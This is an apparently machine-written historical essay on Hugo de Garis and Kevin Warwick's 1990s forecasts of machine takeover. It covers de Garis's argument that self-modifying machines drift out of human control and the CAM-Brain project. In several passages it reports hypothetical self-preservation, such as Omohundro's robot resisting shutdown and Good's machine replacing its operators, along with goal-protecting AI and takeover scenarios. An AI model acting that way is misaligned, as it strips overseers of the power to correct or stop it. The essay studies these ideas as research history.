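# Hugo de Garis and Kevin Warwick: two researchers who forecast machine war and takeover in the 1990s

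## Who de Garis and Warwick were, and what AI looked like in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the Australian researcher Hugo de Garis and the English researcher Kevin Warwick told the public that machines would overtake humanity. De Garis forecast a war, late in the twenty-first century, between people who want to build machines far more intelligent than any human and people who want to stop them. He called these machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". Warwick expected machines to take the deciding power over the world from people fairly soon. Such fears were already old, but they had come mostly from novelists and a few mathematicians. De Garis and Warwick ran laboratories, and both drew on what they were building there.

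### Hugo de Garis

De Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, began in theoretical physics. He worked for a time with David Bohm, a physicist with unorthodox views on quantum mechanics, according to *Hugo de Garis*, a profile written by another AI researcher in about 2001. He then switched to AI. *Genetic programming artificial nervous systems artificial embryos and embryological electronics* (1991) lists him at both an AI and artificial-life unit at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the Center for Artificial Intelligence at George Mason University in Virginia. He received his doctorate in Brussels in 1992, although a seminar biography from George Mason's Krasnow Institute, dating from about 1999, gives the year as 1991. He did not yet have the doctorate when he published his first warning, *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), in *AI Magazine*. The article called for a world conference on the "artilect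 debate".

In 1993 de Garis joined the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR), near Kyoto, where he stayed until 2000. He led its Brain Builder Group, which worked mainly on the CAM-Brain project, his attempt to evolve an artificial brain. He held this post during the years when the press discovered him. In *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, a mailing-list post from December 1997, the writer Damien Broderick (1997) copied a passage from de Garis's web page in which de Garis calls himself head of the group at "a research lab in Kyoto, Japan".

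De Garis worked at ATR, a research lab rather than a university. By its own account, ATR was a private-sector institute that began as a stock company, an awkward form for basic research. Its founders accepted that form because the Japan Key Technology Center, a public fund that could provide up to 70 percent of the research money, would not invest otherwise. The fund paid for projects lasting seven years, or ten at most. Neural networks were a priority at ATR from the start, and the institute still cites a 1997 *Business Week* survey that ranked it fourth in the world in AI and artificial life, alongside MIT and Stanford. De Garis's laboratory was well regarded, but its funding was temporary. The fund's investment ended in 2001, and the laboratory closed that February.

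By then he had left for Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels. He signed a February 2001 essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, as head of the Brain Builder Group there. Starlab went bankrupt that June, according to Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*. Within months he was an associate professor of computer science at Utah State University, and the title page of his 2001 draft of *The Artilect War* gives his address there. He was still at Utah State when the book came out in 2005. In 2006 he moved to China, first to Wuhan University and then to Xiamen University, where he directed what he called the China-Brain Project on a grant of 3 million yuan. He retired in late 2010.

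"Academic roboticist" is a poor label for de Garis in the years that made him known, because he worked at an institute that was legally a company and his group evolved circuits. The only robot the group planned was a kitten, meant to give the artificial brain a body.

### Kevin Warwick

Kevin Warwick told his life story to Tom Abram (2019) in *Professor Kevin Warwick*, an oral-history interview for the Archives of IT. He was born in Coventry in 1954, left school at sixteen, and in 1970 became an apprentice with the Post Office, which then ran Britain's telephones. He spent three years as an apprentice and three as a technician, and taught himself A-level physics from a library book in his coffee breaks. In 1976 he left for Aston University, where he took a first-class degree in electrical and electronic engineering.

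Warwick's doctorate, at Imperial College London, was in computer control, the study of how a computer can run a heating system or a robot and keep it stable. His 1982 thesis was on self-tuning controllers, which measure how a machine responds and adjust their own settings to suit. He lectured at Newcastle from 1982 to 1985, then held a post at Oxford and worked briefly at the University of Warwick.

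In the summer of 1988 Warwick became Professor of Cybernetics and head of department at the University of Reading. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and few universities had a department for it. A Times Higher Education profile gives his age at appointment as 32, but by his own dates he was 34. The department had about seven academics and too few students, and he told Abram that his task was to make the course more interesting and bring in research money. A professor who appeared on television would have helped with both, which is relevant to what his critics say about publicity.

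He held the Reading chair when he published *March of the Machines*, his 1997 book arguing that robots will take over, and still held it during his implant experiments of 1998 and 2002. In 2000 he gave the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a televised series for young people, under the title *The Rise of Robots*. He moved to Coventry University in 2014 as deputy vice-chancellor for research, and is now emeritus professor at both universities.

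### Neural networks, genetic algorithms and robots that learn

Both men worked with neural networks. An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes some input numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and puts out

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

where $f$ is a fixed rule, for instance "1 if the sum passes a threshold, otherwise 0". A neural network is a set of these neurons in which the outputs of some serve as inputs to others. Once the wiring is fixed, everything the network does depends on the weights, so "training" a network means searching for weights that make it behave as its builders want.

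De Garis used a genetic algorithm for the search. If a network has 100 weights and eight binary digits encode each one, the whole network can be written as a string of 800 zeros and ones. The algorithm starts with a few dozen random strings, builds and runs the network that each one describes, and gives it a score, called its "fitness". It then discards the low scorers, splices pieces of the high scorers together to make new strings, flips a few digits at random, and repeats the process. After hundreds of generations, the best string may describe a network that does the job quite well.

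Nobody needs to know why a good string is good, and de Garis thought this was the method's great attraction. In the 1991 paper he called it "applied evolution" and argued that it could produce an artificial nervous system even if the result was too complicated for anyone to analyse. He also expected engineers to "grow" circuits directly in special hardware. That idea became evolvable hardware, in which a genetic algorithm, instead of an engineer, determines the layout of reconfigurable electronic circuits. According to the Krasnow Institute biography, de Garis created the field in 1992, but Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced its best-known early result. In 1996 Thompson evolved a circuit that used fewer than 40 logic gates to distinguish between tones. Some of those gates had no logical connection to the rest, yet the circuit depended on them.

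Thompson's chip fairly represents the method's abilities and limits. The search produced a working circuit that no engineer would have designed, but only for one tiny task for which a person had written an exact scoring rule. Nobody knew how to write such a rule for "intelligence", or had much reason to think that a search that could find a circuit of 40 gates could also produce a brain.

Warwick's group at Reading built small wheeled robots that learned by trial and error. Such a robot has a few distance sensors, two motors and a very small neural network connecting them. After each movement, the program strengthens the weights that produced it if the sensors register open space, and weakens them if they register a wall. After enough trials, the robot moves around the room without hitting things. The 1999 *Guinness Book of Records* credited Warwick with the first robot learning experiment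 over the internet, in which a robot at Reading learned to avoid obstacles and then passed the skill to another in New York State.

Warwick concluded from such machines that learning makes them hard to predict. A robot has different senses from ours, so it learns different things from the same room. Once a machine learns, he told Abram, "it can make decisions that you don't know about". He compared machine intelligence to that of a cow or a spider, which is real but different from ours, and he was impatient with textbooks that said only people could be creative.

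Warwick's favourite example is a robot called Roger, which Reading students built to run a half marathon. Roger was meant to follow an infrared transmitter on Warwick's back at a distance of two metres. Some way into the race, its sensor picked up infrared from the sun, and Roger set off towards the sun and crashed at the roadside. For Warwick, the lesson was that a machine can do exactly what its builders specified and still not do what they wanted, a serious point that later researchers made at length. But Roger's failure to distinguish the transmitter from the sun also suggests that machines would not be running the world soon.

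### How modest AI was

Roger was not unusually crude. In the mid-1980s Warwick and a colleague at Newcastle had won a very large European grant for a robot that would look into a pot of mixed parts, choose a bolt or a screw and pick it up, which he remembered as a hard problem for its time. By the mid-1990s the field had a poor reputation. According to an entry on the word "artilect" on the language site World Wide Words, the term artificial intelligence had become "a joke in some circles", and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national drive to build reasoning computers, had fallen short of its aims. The entry attributes the revival of interest partly to Aibo, Sony's toy dog. The field did have real successes, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 but could only play chess.

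Neural networks in particular were small, and they stayed small for years. Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on catastrophic risk from AI, that they became the main approach to building capable AI only from 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale them up. De Garis was ahead of his field in wanting enormous networks. Even so, the artificial brain he was planning in his February 2001 essay was to have nearly 100 million neurons, about a thousandth of the roughly 100 billion in a human brain. He granted in the same essay that size and speed are prerequisites for intelligence but do not produce it by themselves.

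"Real AI", de Garis said in the *Hugo de Garis* profile, "is still many decades away", because nobody knew how a brain stores a memory or what an idea is, and the tools of the day were "too primitive". He based his forecast on where he thought the hardware was going rather than on his own demonstrations. Warwick relied more on his robots, and he expected his forecast to come true sooner.

### The intelligence explosion, and the people who took it up

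Both forecasts draw on an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The argument is weakest at the step from "better" to "explosion". If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fit into two years, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. If each takes twice as long instead, because the easy improvements are made first, ten redesigns take 1,023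 years. Good's argument does not establish which case is real. De Garis adopted the fast version almost unchanged, with machines that redesign themselves faster the smarter they get. Warwick's forecast could work without such rapid improvement. Looking back in 2019, he told Abram that a fairly simple fighting machine could turn on its owners merely by learning the wrong lesson about who its enemies were.

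The AI risk researchers, who made catastrophic risk from advanced AI a subject of research, began to organise in 2000. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build a safe superhuman AI. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Burden treats Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the leading figures of the period, which ended with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

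When Yudkowsky's institute opened, de Garis had been publishing his warning for eleven years and Warwick's book had been out for three. Both were working scientists who had told a wide public that machines would become more intelligent than people and that people might not survive it. The people at the institute believed nearly the same thing, but they gave the two men little weight. Did the arguments and the machines themselves give them good reason to do so, or did they dismiss a sound warning because of who gave it?

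## De Garis's 1989 argument that self-modifying machines cannot be kept obedient

De Garis wrote two versions of his first warning, one for AI researchers in *AI Magazine* and one for philosophers. He wrote the philosophers' version in May 1989, and the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published it in 1990 under the subtitle "Moral Dilemmas Concerning the Ultra Intelligent Machine". In it he argued that nobody could keep an artilect obedient for long. His later forecast of war depends on this argument, because people would have little reason to fight over machines they could count on to obey.

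### The argument in steps

De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, did not number his steps, but the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Within one or two human generations, or 20 to 50 years, engineers will be able to build brain-like machines with millions or even billions of artificial neurons. Neurophysiologists will experiment on these machines, work out how brains function, and hand the principles back to the engineers.
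2. A sufficiently intelligent machine can run "Darwinian experiments" on its own structure and keep the changes that succeed.
3. Improvement feeds on itself. The smarter the machine, the better and faster it redesigns itself, until it passes a "take-off point" beyond which people are to it as mice are to people.
4. The experiments are random, and some of them may alter the machine's "moral circuits", so that it no longer feels any sympathy for people.
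5. People can neither foresee nor judge such changes, because that would take a greater intellect than theirs.
6. So a moral code that people install at the start gives them no lasting assurance.

The first step of the argument was optimistic for 1989 but not eccentric. In *AI Magazine*, de Garis allowed one generation for building computers with as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons, and a second for learning how to use them. David Waltz, of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, had already estimated similar dates for the hardware in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Five of the company's Connection Machines, at $4 million each, had one four-millionth of the brain's estimated processing power. If speed rose a thousandfold every ten years, a $20 million computer would match the brain's processing power by 2012. Matching its memory would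 take until about 2017, with memory prices falling tenfold every five years. Waltz thought the software would probably take much longer.

De Garis supported the second and third steps mainly by comparing hardware. Signals in electronic components travel about a million times faster than signals in nerves. Genes fix the brain's architecture, whereas a machine could go on adding components. (He credited the brain with a trillion neurons, about ten times the usual figure, but the difference does not affect his argument.) These comparisons suggest that a machine could become very large and very fast, but they do not show that it would know how to improve itself. De Garis relied on Good's intelligence explosion for that claim.

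The argument depends most on its fourth step. De Garis held that human morality is a product of biological evolution and has a physical basis, like any other attitude. People kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms because they see them as inferior. A machine might come to see people the same way, and if materials ran short it might decide to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species. He gave no estimate of how likely this was. He concluded only that people could never be sure of the machines' attitudes, which is a much weaker claim than predicting an attack and much easier to defend.

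For the same reason, de Garis rejected the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. The laws forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and let it protect itself only where the first two laws permit. De Garis thought the laws were inappropriate for a machine that makes random changes to itself, since those changes could alter the laws.

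De Garis also conceded that engineers would build machines that showed real intelligence and remained totally obedient. But he refused to call these machines artilects, and wrote that an artilect is "by definition" beyond human control. Part of his conclusion is therefore true by definition. The open question is whether anyone would build uncontrollable machines if obedient ones were available, and his answer to that was political.

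### The puzzle about top-level goals

De Garis's most original passage is about how a machine could judge a change to its own goals. A machine might have a routine for recognising faces, a higher routine that scores the first by its errors, and a still higher one that decides whether accuracy matters more than speed. This chain has to end somewhere, and at the top are what de Garis called "givens", structures that determine how the machine works and that no higher routine evaluates. If the machine rewrites its givens, how can it tell whether the new ones are better?

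Suppose an experiment replaces the machine's top-level goal of keeping people safe with the goal of acquiring knowledge. The change is a disaster when judged by the old goal but an obvious improvement when judged by the new one, and the machine has no third standard by which to decide between them.

Animals don't judge whether their own mutations are good, but mutations that help them survive and reproduce tend to persist. De Garis thought it "just possible" that artilects would have no alternative to the same test. He saw a difficulty, because a survival test means little unless something dies, and an artilect might be practically immortal. If a machine produced altered offspring and judged the experiment a failure, the offspring might not agree to be terminated. If they refused, every experiment would add another immortal consumer of scarce resources. De Garis listed three options. The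 machines could limit their experiments and stagnate, replace old versions with new ones, or migrate into space in search of resources.

If survival does become the test, the outlook for people seems worse than the fourth step alone implies. Random changes could make a machine kinder as easily as crueller, but the test would preserve sympathy for people only where it helped the machine survive, or at least did little to hinder its survival. De Garis did not draw this inference, although it would have strengthened his case.

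De Garis was right that no standard stands above a machine's highest one, but the machine does not need a higher standard to judge a change to its goal. It can predict whether the change would serve the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to keep people safe can predict that it would stop protecting them if its only goal became knowledge, so it will leave its goal alone. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later built this rule into his Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes his conclusion that the program can rewrite even its goal only if the rewrite is useful "according to the present utility function". A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

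De Garis may have found survival a natural answer because he thought in terms of evolution. But the puzzle does not arise in the genetic algorithms he later used, because their scoring rule stays outside the population and no candidate design can alter it. An artilect's scoring rule would be part of the machine itself, so its own experiments could change it.

### Omohundro's case that machines would protect their goals

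Nearly twenty years later, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised the point about old goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He presented the paper in March 2008 at a conference in Memphis, and the conference website also carries a paper by de Garis.

Omohundro (2009) set out the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his Memphis presentation. A system with a goal takes the actions most likely to achieve it, which can include changing its own software or hardware. A change that makes the system more efficient helps it for the rest of its existence, but one that slightly alters the goal does harm for just as long, by the standard of the present goal. The system therefore has equally strong reasons to improve itself and to study each change carefully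 before making it. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, a change the agent would guard against if it could foresee it.

He allowed some exceptions. A goal might refer to its own stored form, such as one that rewards the machine for every moment at which the stored goal equals zero. A machine short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expected to use. A machine in a conflict might add a desire to take revenge even to its own detriment, and reveal this desire to its rivals to deter them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, adds that a defeated military system would accept altered goals that kept something of the old ones if the alternative was destruction. In the last two cases the machine changes its goal because the change serves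 the goal it already has, so they do not support de Garis's argument.

De Garis and Omohundro disagree because they assume that machines modify themselves in different ways. De Garis's machine tries a random change and then looks at the result, while Omohundro's predicts the result before making the change. If each redesign carries a 1 percent chance of destroying the machine's concern for people without the machine noticing, the concern survives 100 redesigns with a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, and 500 redesigns with a probability below 1 percent. If the machine instead gets better at checking its changes, so that the risk halves with each redesign, the risks add up to less than 2 percent, however many redesigns follow.

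This is a problem for de Garis because his third step supports the second scenario. A machine that keeps getting better at redesigning itself should also get better at predicting how a redesign will affect its goals. De Garis assumed that the machine's skill would grow without limit, yet that it would still experiment on itself without being able to predict the results.

A defender of de Garis could reply that the machine has a similar problem. In his fifth step, people cannot understand the changes because that takes a greater intellect than they have, but each version of the machine also has a successor smarter than itself. The gap is smaller, and the machine can inspect its own design in a way that people cannot inspect their brains. The disagreement depends largely on whether the machine's ability to check will keep pace with the complexity of what it has to check, and nothing guarantees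 that it will.

Later researchers put the question into mathematics. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled an agent that at each step $t$ chooses a pair

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$$

where $\check{a}_t$ is an ordinary action in the world and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. It can keep the old function or pick another. They proved that this freedom is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its self-modifications will do and evaluates the future by its current utility function. One of their examples shows what can go wrong. An agent that earns rewards for playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. If it evaluates the future by the function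 it will have then, the replacement looks perfect, and it has no further reason to play chess. If it evaluates the future by the original function, the replacement is worthless.

Many learning systems do not meet these conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that "model-free" agents, which learn which actions pay off without building a model of the world, do not evaluate future scenarios by their current goals. Warwick's wheeled robots seem to have been of this kind. Other agents cannot predict how a self-modification will affect their later behaviour. A machine that has learned its goal, rather than being given it, may even judge by that goal that the goal should be replaced. Omohundro expected powerful systems of every design to converge on the careful kind of agent, but a system could modify itself a good deal before that happened.

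Careful agents are not safe either if they are slightly imperfect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by a small amount $\epsilon$. The agent also discounts the future: value one step away counts for only a fraction $\gamma$ of value now. A modification that will destroy an amount $L$ of value from step $t$ onwards therefore looks today like a loss of only $\gamma^{t-1}L$. The agent may accept it as long as that figure is no more than $\epsilon$, so the real loss at step $t$ can be as large as

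$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where the second term is the most value that any agent could obtain. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that maximum is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at the fiftieth, and by the sixty-seventh the agent may have lost everything.

This result is the best formal support for de Garis's worry, although his machine drifts because it changes at random, while this one drifts because it tolerates small errors that do their harm far in the future. Tětek and colleagues also found that other flaws, such as mistaken beliefs about the world, do not grow in this way if the agent otherwise chooses perfectly. Their figures describe the worst case for an agent that can change itself freely and that no human operator can correct, so a real machine might do much better. But de Garis claimed only that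 people could not be sure, and a worst case is enough to support that claim. His argument does not prove that values must drift, but it gives a fairly good reason not to rely on them staying the same.

Stable goals would not make a machine obedient either. Omohundro warned that even a chess robot would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. De Garis thought that a good initial code would not last. If Omohundro is right, a machine would protect its original goals, including any mistakes in them, and its designers might get no chance to correct those mistakes.

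### Why de Garis expected a ban to fail

De Garis compared AI researchers in the late 1980s with nuclear physicists in the 1930s. He wrote that when physicists learned the uranium atom could split, very few of them thought hard about a war that might kill billions. He feared that AI researchers would rush ahead in the same way. He thought the AI case was worse because a bomb is "totally stupid" and stays under human control, whereas an artilect has a mind of its own. But the physicists already had fission in the laboratory, while nobody in 1989 had a machine that could redesign itself.

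He also reported growing disquiet among AI researchers, citing only Waltz and himself. But Waltz showed little alarm in his *Daedalus* essay. He expected intelligent machines to have no motivation "in any ordinary human sense", because human drives come from evolution and a machine would lack them unless programmers put them in. De Garis's Darwinian experiments are one way a machine might acquire such drives anyway. Waltz ended by recommending "study and policy planning now", partly to get the most benefit from the machines.

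De Garis expected the armed forces to build the uncontrollable machines. A ban would need a world state strong enough to enforce it, which he thought unlikely to exist within 20 to 50 years. Without one, each military power would argue that it could not risk stopping in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots", and governments would keep funding the work until it was too late. This argument explains well why states would want more capable machines, but less well why they would want disobedient ones, since a general has as much to fear as the enemy from a soldier robot that rewrites its own loyalties. De Garis needed the further premise that the race would push armies to accept self-modification because it made the machines stronger, but he did not state it.

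His remedy was a "skeleton world government" within a generation. He hoped that global telecommunications and an emerging world language would make this less naive than it sounded, but he had just said that a ban would probably fail because there was no world state. He asked his readers to imagine a moratorium, without quite demanding one, and to consider whether it should last forever, since some people would think it a "crime" on a cosmic scale to block the next stage of evolution. He expected that disagreement to divide people into Cosmists and Terras, the two sides in the war he later forecast. He considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there, but the artilects might come back. More practically, he asked philosophers to create a new branch of applied ethics to study the problem.

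### What Butler, Good and Cade had already written

Much of this was old. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pen name Cellarius. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them. Even so, he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler had the idea of machine succession and an extreme version of the Terran position, but he described people breeding the machines rather than machines modifying themselves.

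The economist Alfred Marshall described machines that vary by accident to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thought about self-reproducing machines. His imaginary machine makes copies of itself that differ slightly, and the copies best suited to their surroundings last longest. Marshall thought natural selection might help such machines develop strong sympathy and moral character, whereas de Garis feared that their sympathy would disappear. Marshall's paper was not published until 1994, so de Garis could not have known of it in 1989.

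De Garis owed most to Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess what principles machines would use to design later ones. This covers the first and third of de Garis's steps and much of the fifth. De Garis borrowed Good's term for his subtitle but left Good out of his references. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas that omits de Garis, quotes Good as writing in 1959 that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good explained that a switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the implications, nineteen years before de Garis asked for a conference.

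The military argument was familiar too. The same timeline quotes the British author C. Maxwell Cade, who in 1966 foresaw a dilemma for any state that let a superhuman machine advise it. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice worse, but leaving it unrestricted would in effect hand the machine control of the country. Any country that gave up control in this way would soon dominate the others, so the major powers would have to choose between surrendering to their own machines and submitting to another country's. Cade's reasoning is tighter than de Garis's because it explains why a government would knowingly give up control. Cade expected the result to be a single world dictatorship, while de Garis hoped that a world government, set up in time, would prevent the worst.

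The closest forerunner was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned against goal-achieving programs that increase their own power by "learning and self-evolution methods". He wrote that the slightest accident of careless design could lead such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. Minsky placed the danger in the original design, and Good hoped to avert it by choosing the right aim. De Garis added that even a careful design with the right aim might not be enough, because the machine would keep changing after its makers had finished. He also asked what standard the machine would use to judge a change to its own highest goal, a question that Butler, Good, Cade and Minsky do not seem to have raised.

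## The CAM-Brain project: de Garis's attempt to evolve an artificial brain

In 1989 de Garis warned about machines that evolve beyond what their makers can follow. At ATR he tried to build a similar machine that was small and harmless. His CAM-Brain project began in 1993, when most neural networks had tens or hundreds of neurons, and aimed to build an artificial brain with a billion by 2001. "CAM" stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which updates its state by a fixed rule based on the states of its neighbours. De Garis planned to grow small neural networks inside such a grid, evolve each one for a single task, and connect thousands of them into a brain that would control a robot kitten.

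*An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) traces the idea to de Garis's earlier work. Michael Korkin was the engineer whose company, Genobyte of Boulder, Colorado, built the project's hardware. De Garis had evolved a network that made a pair of simulated stick legs walk, and then a simulated four-legged creature, Lizzy, with a separate network for each behaviour. He reasoned that if a dozen networks gave Lizzy a few behaviours, thousands might make a brain. But each added network slowed the simulation, and his Macintosh could not usefully run more than a dozen.

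### How a circuit grew, ran and bred

De Garis called one evolved network a "module". Each module started from a chromosome, here a string of 91,008 binary digits, which described a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells. Each of the 13,824 cells had six digits, one per face, for a total of 82,944. Neurons could occupy only one cell in twelve, or 1,152 places, and the remaining 8,064 digits provide seven for each place. That is enough for one digit to set whether the place holds a neuron, and six to set whether signals arriving at each of its faces count for or against firing.

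The circuit then grew. At the first tick of the clock, each neuron read its six digits. A 1 made the blank cell touching that face part of an axon, which carries signals away from a neuron, and a 0 made it part of a dendrite, which carries signals towards one. At the next tick, the new cells read their own digits and, wherever they found a 1, turned a blank neighbour into a cell of their own type. After several hundred ticks, branching axons and dendrites filled the cube.

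Next, the machine sent signals through the circuit. Each signal was a single digit, 1 for a pulse and 0 for none. Where an axon met another neuron's dendrite, the pulse crossed over. When it reached the neuron, it added 1 to a counter or subtracted 1. Once the counter passed a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fired its own pulse and the counter returned to zero. These neurons had no finely adjustable weights, so a module's behavior depended mostly on the layout of its wiring.

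To score the circuit, the machine compared its output with a target that an engineer had written down. A string of pulses is awkward to compare with something smooth, such as the movement of a leg, so the machine first turned the pulses into a curve:

$$y_t = \sum_k h_k\, s_{t-k}$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 if the module fired at tick $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the numbers $h_k$ are a fixed shape that each pulse adds to the curve. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, give the example 1, 4, 9, 5, −2. With this shape, two pulses in a row add up to 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2, because the second copy starts one tick after the first. A circuit is fitter when the total gap between its curve and the target is smaller.

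Finally, the genetic algorithm bred the next generation from the best chromosomes. A run used 30 to 100 circuits and 200 to 600 generations, so it tested at most 60,000 chromosomes out of roughly 10<sup>27,396</sup> possible ones. It is a little surprising that this worked, but de Garis and colleagues suggested that a task may have so many acceptable solutions that the search soon finds one.

### Why the project needed reprogrammable chips

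Testing one circuit could take 1,000 ticks, and every tick updated all 13,824 cells. A full run therefore needed

$$60{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 13{,}824 \approx 829 \text{ billion}$$

cell updates. The group's first special machine, the CAM-8 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made 200 million updates a second and took 69 minutes to evolve one module. Ten thousand modules would have taken it about 500 days.

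De Garis found a faster way in the summer of 1992, when an engineer at George Mason University told him about field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs. An FPGA is a chip whose logic and wiring the user can set, and reset as often as needed, by loading a string of binary digits. De Garis saw that a genetic algorithm could supply the string. He and Korkin chose a Xilinx chip family that accepted random strings without burning out and allowed small changes without a complete reload.

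Korkin's CAM-Brain Machine, or CBM, used 72 of these chips. Each chip held 192 cells, for a total of 13,824, exactly one cube, and all of the cells updated at once. At 11 million ticks a second, the machine performed 152 billion cell updates a second, about 750 times the rate of the CAM-8. De Garis and colleagues advertised that it could evolve one module in "about a second". By their own figures, the full run took about five and a half seconds, down from an hour, and only a shorter run, with 100 generations of 100 circuits, came close to one second.

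To reach this speed, the group had to use a cruder neuron. Its earlier three-dimensional automaton used signals of eight binary digits instead of one and more than 60,000 rules, far too many to build into the chips. De Garis and colleagues admitted that one-digit signals might limit what the modules could evolve to do. Evolution also controlled less of the hardware than in Adrian Thompson's chip at Sussex, where it arranged the logic gates themselves. In the CBM, Korkin's engineers fixed the circuit of a cell, and the chromosome determined only each cell's role.

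### From 1,000 neurons to 75 million

The figure of 75 million neurons is the product of two maximums. Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues (1999), in *CoDi Technique*, give the final design as 64,640 modules with up to 1,152 neurons each:

$$64{,}640 \times 1{,}152 = 74{,}465{,}280$$

That figure measures memory. The chips held one module at a time, so the machine loaded a module, ran it briefly, stored its output and loaded the next. BioProcess Online (1999) reported that the neurons were real electronic devices rather than software simulations, but this was true of only about a thousand of them at any moment.

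Sharing the chips also made a bigger brain run more slowly. The 1998 design had room for 32,768 modules, and Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* put its speed at 300 updates of the whole brain per second. Doubling the number of modules cut this to just under 150. De Garis and colleagues had written that controlling a robot takes 50 to 100 ticks per module, 10 to 20 times a second, or at least 500 updates per second. By that standard the machine could have run at most about 19,000 modules, or 22 million neurons, in real time. De Garis nevertheless continued to describe the full 75 million neurons as fast enough for a robot.

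In a 1996 paper, de Garis had expected circuits of a thousand neurons within a year or so, a million within five years, and a billion "and upwards" by 2001. On his web page of December 1997, which Broderick copied, he put the count at 10 million already and said the billion was on schedule. A year later the maximum was 40 million, though he and his colleagues thought the billion "still reachable if we really want". In 2001, the machine had room for 7.4 percent of the billion neurons he had forecast.

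The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, about 1,343 times as many as a full CBM, and its neurons are far better connected. De Garis later estimated that the brain has a quadrillion connections, or 10,000 per neuron. In a full module, each neuron has about eleven cells of wiring. Since each cell has six faces, a neuron could touch a few dozen others on average at most.

### What single modules could do

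The group had evolved its first modules in software before the machine arrived, and those are the ones with detailed published results.

| Task of the module | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or: fire if exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 outputs correct, after about 20 generations | de Garis and colleagues |
| Timer: silent for 30 ticks, firing for 20, silent for 20 | Perfect after about 150 generations, later after about 50 | de Garis and colleagues |
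| Longer timer with five alternating stretches | 104 of 110 outputs correct | de Garis and colleagues |
| Fire often, but seldom when a switch is on | 42 more pulses in 90 ticks with the switch off | de Garis and colleagues |
| Tell a line moving down a grid from random dots | 35 more pulses in about 90 ticks for the line | de Garis and colleagues |
| Turn the frequency of incoming pulses into a delay | Quality 0.974 out of 1, on the training examples | Buller and colleagues |
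| Memory: four pulses switch it on, four at another input switch it off | Perfect on 32 new examples | Buller and colleagues |

The exclusive-or module did better than its score suggests, since 15 of its 16 wrong outputs came from the few ticks a signal needs to cross the cube. The memory unit is perhaps the best result in the table, because Buller and colleagues tested it on examples that were not used to evolve it. It also responded correctly to three pulses in a row, and almost correctly to two, although neither was required.

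De Garis and colleagues were proudest of the line detector, which imitated a kind of cell in the cat's visual system whose discovery had won David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel a Nobel Prize. They had "no idea" how the evolved circuit worked and accepted this as a drawback of the method, which they thought gave "superior engineering, but inferior science". That was a fair description, but an engineer could have written a program for any task in the table in an afternoon, so the case for evolution depended on harder tasks that were still to come.

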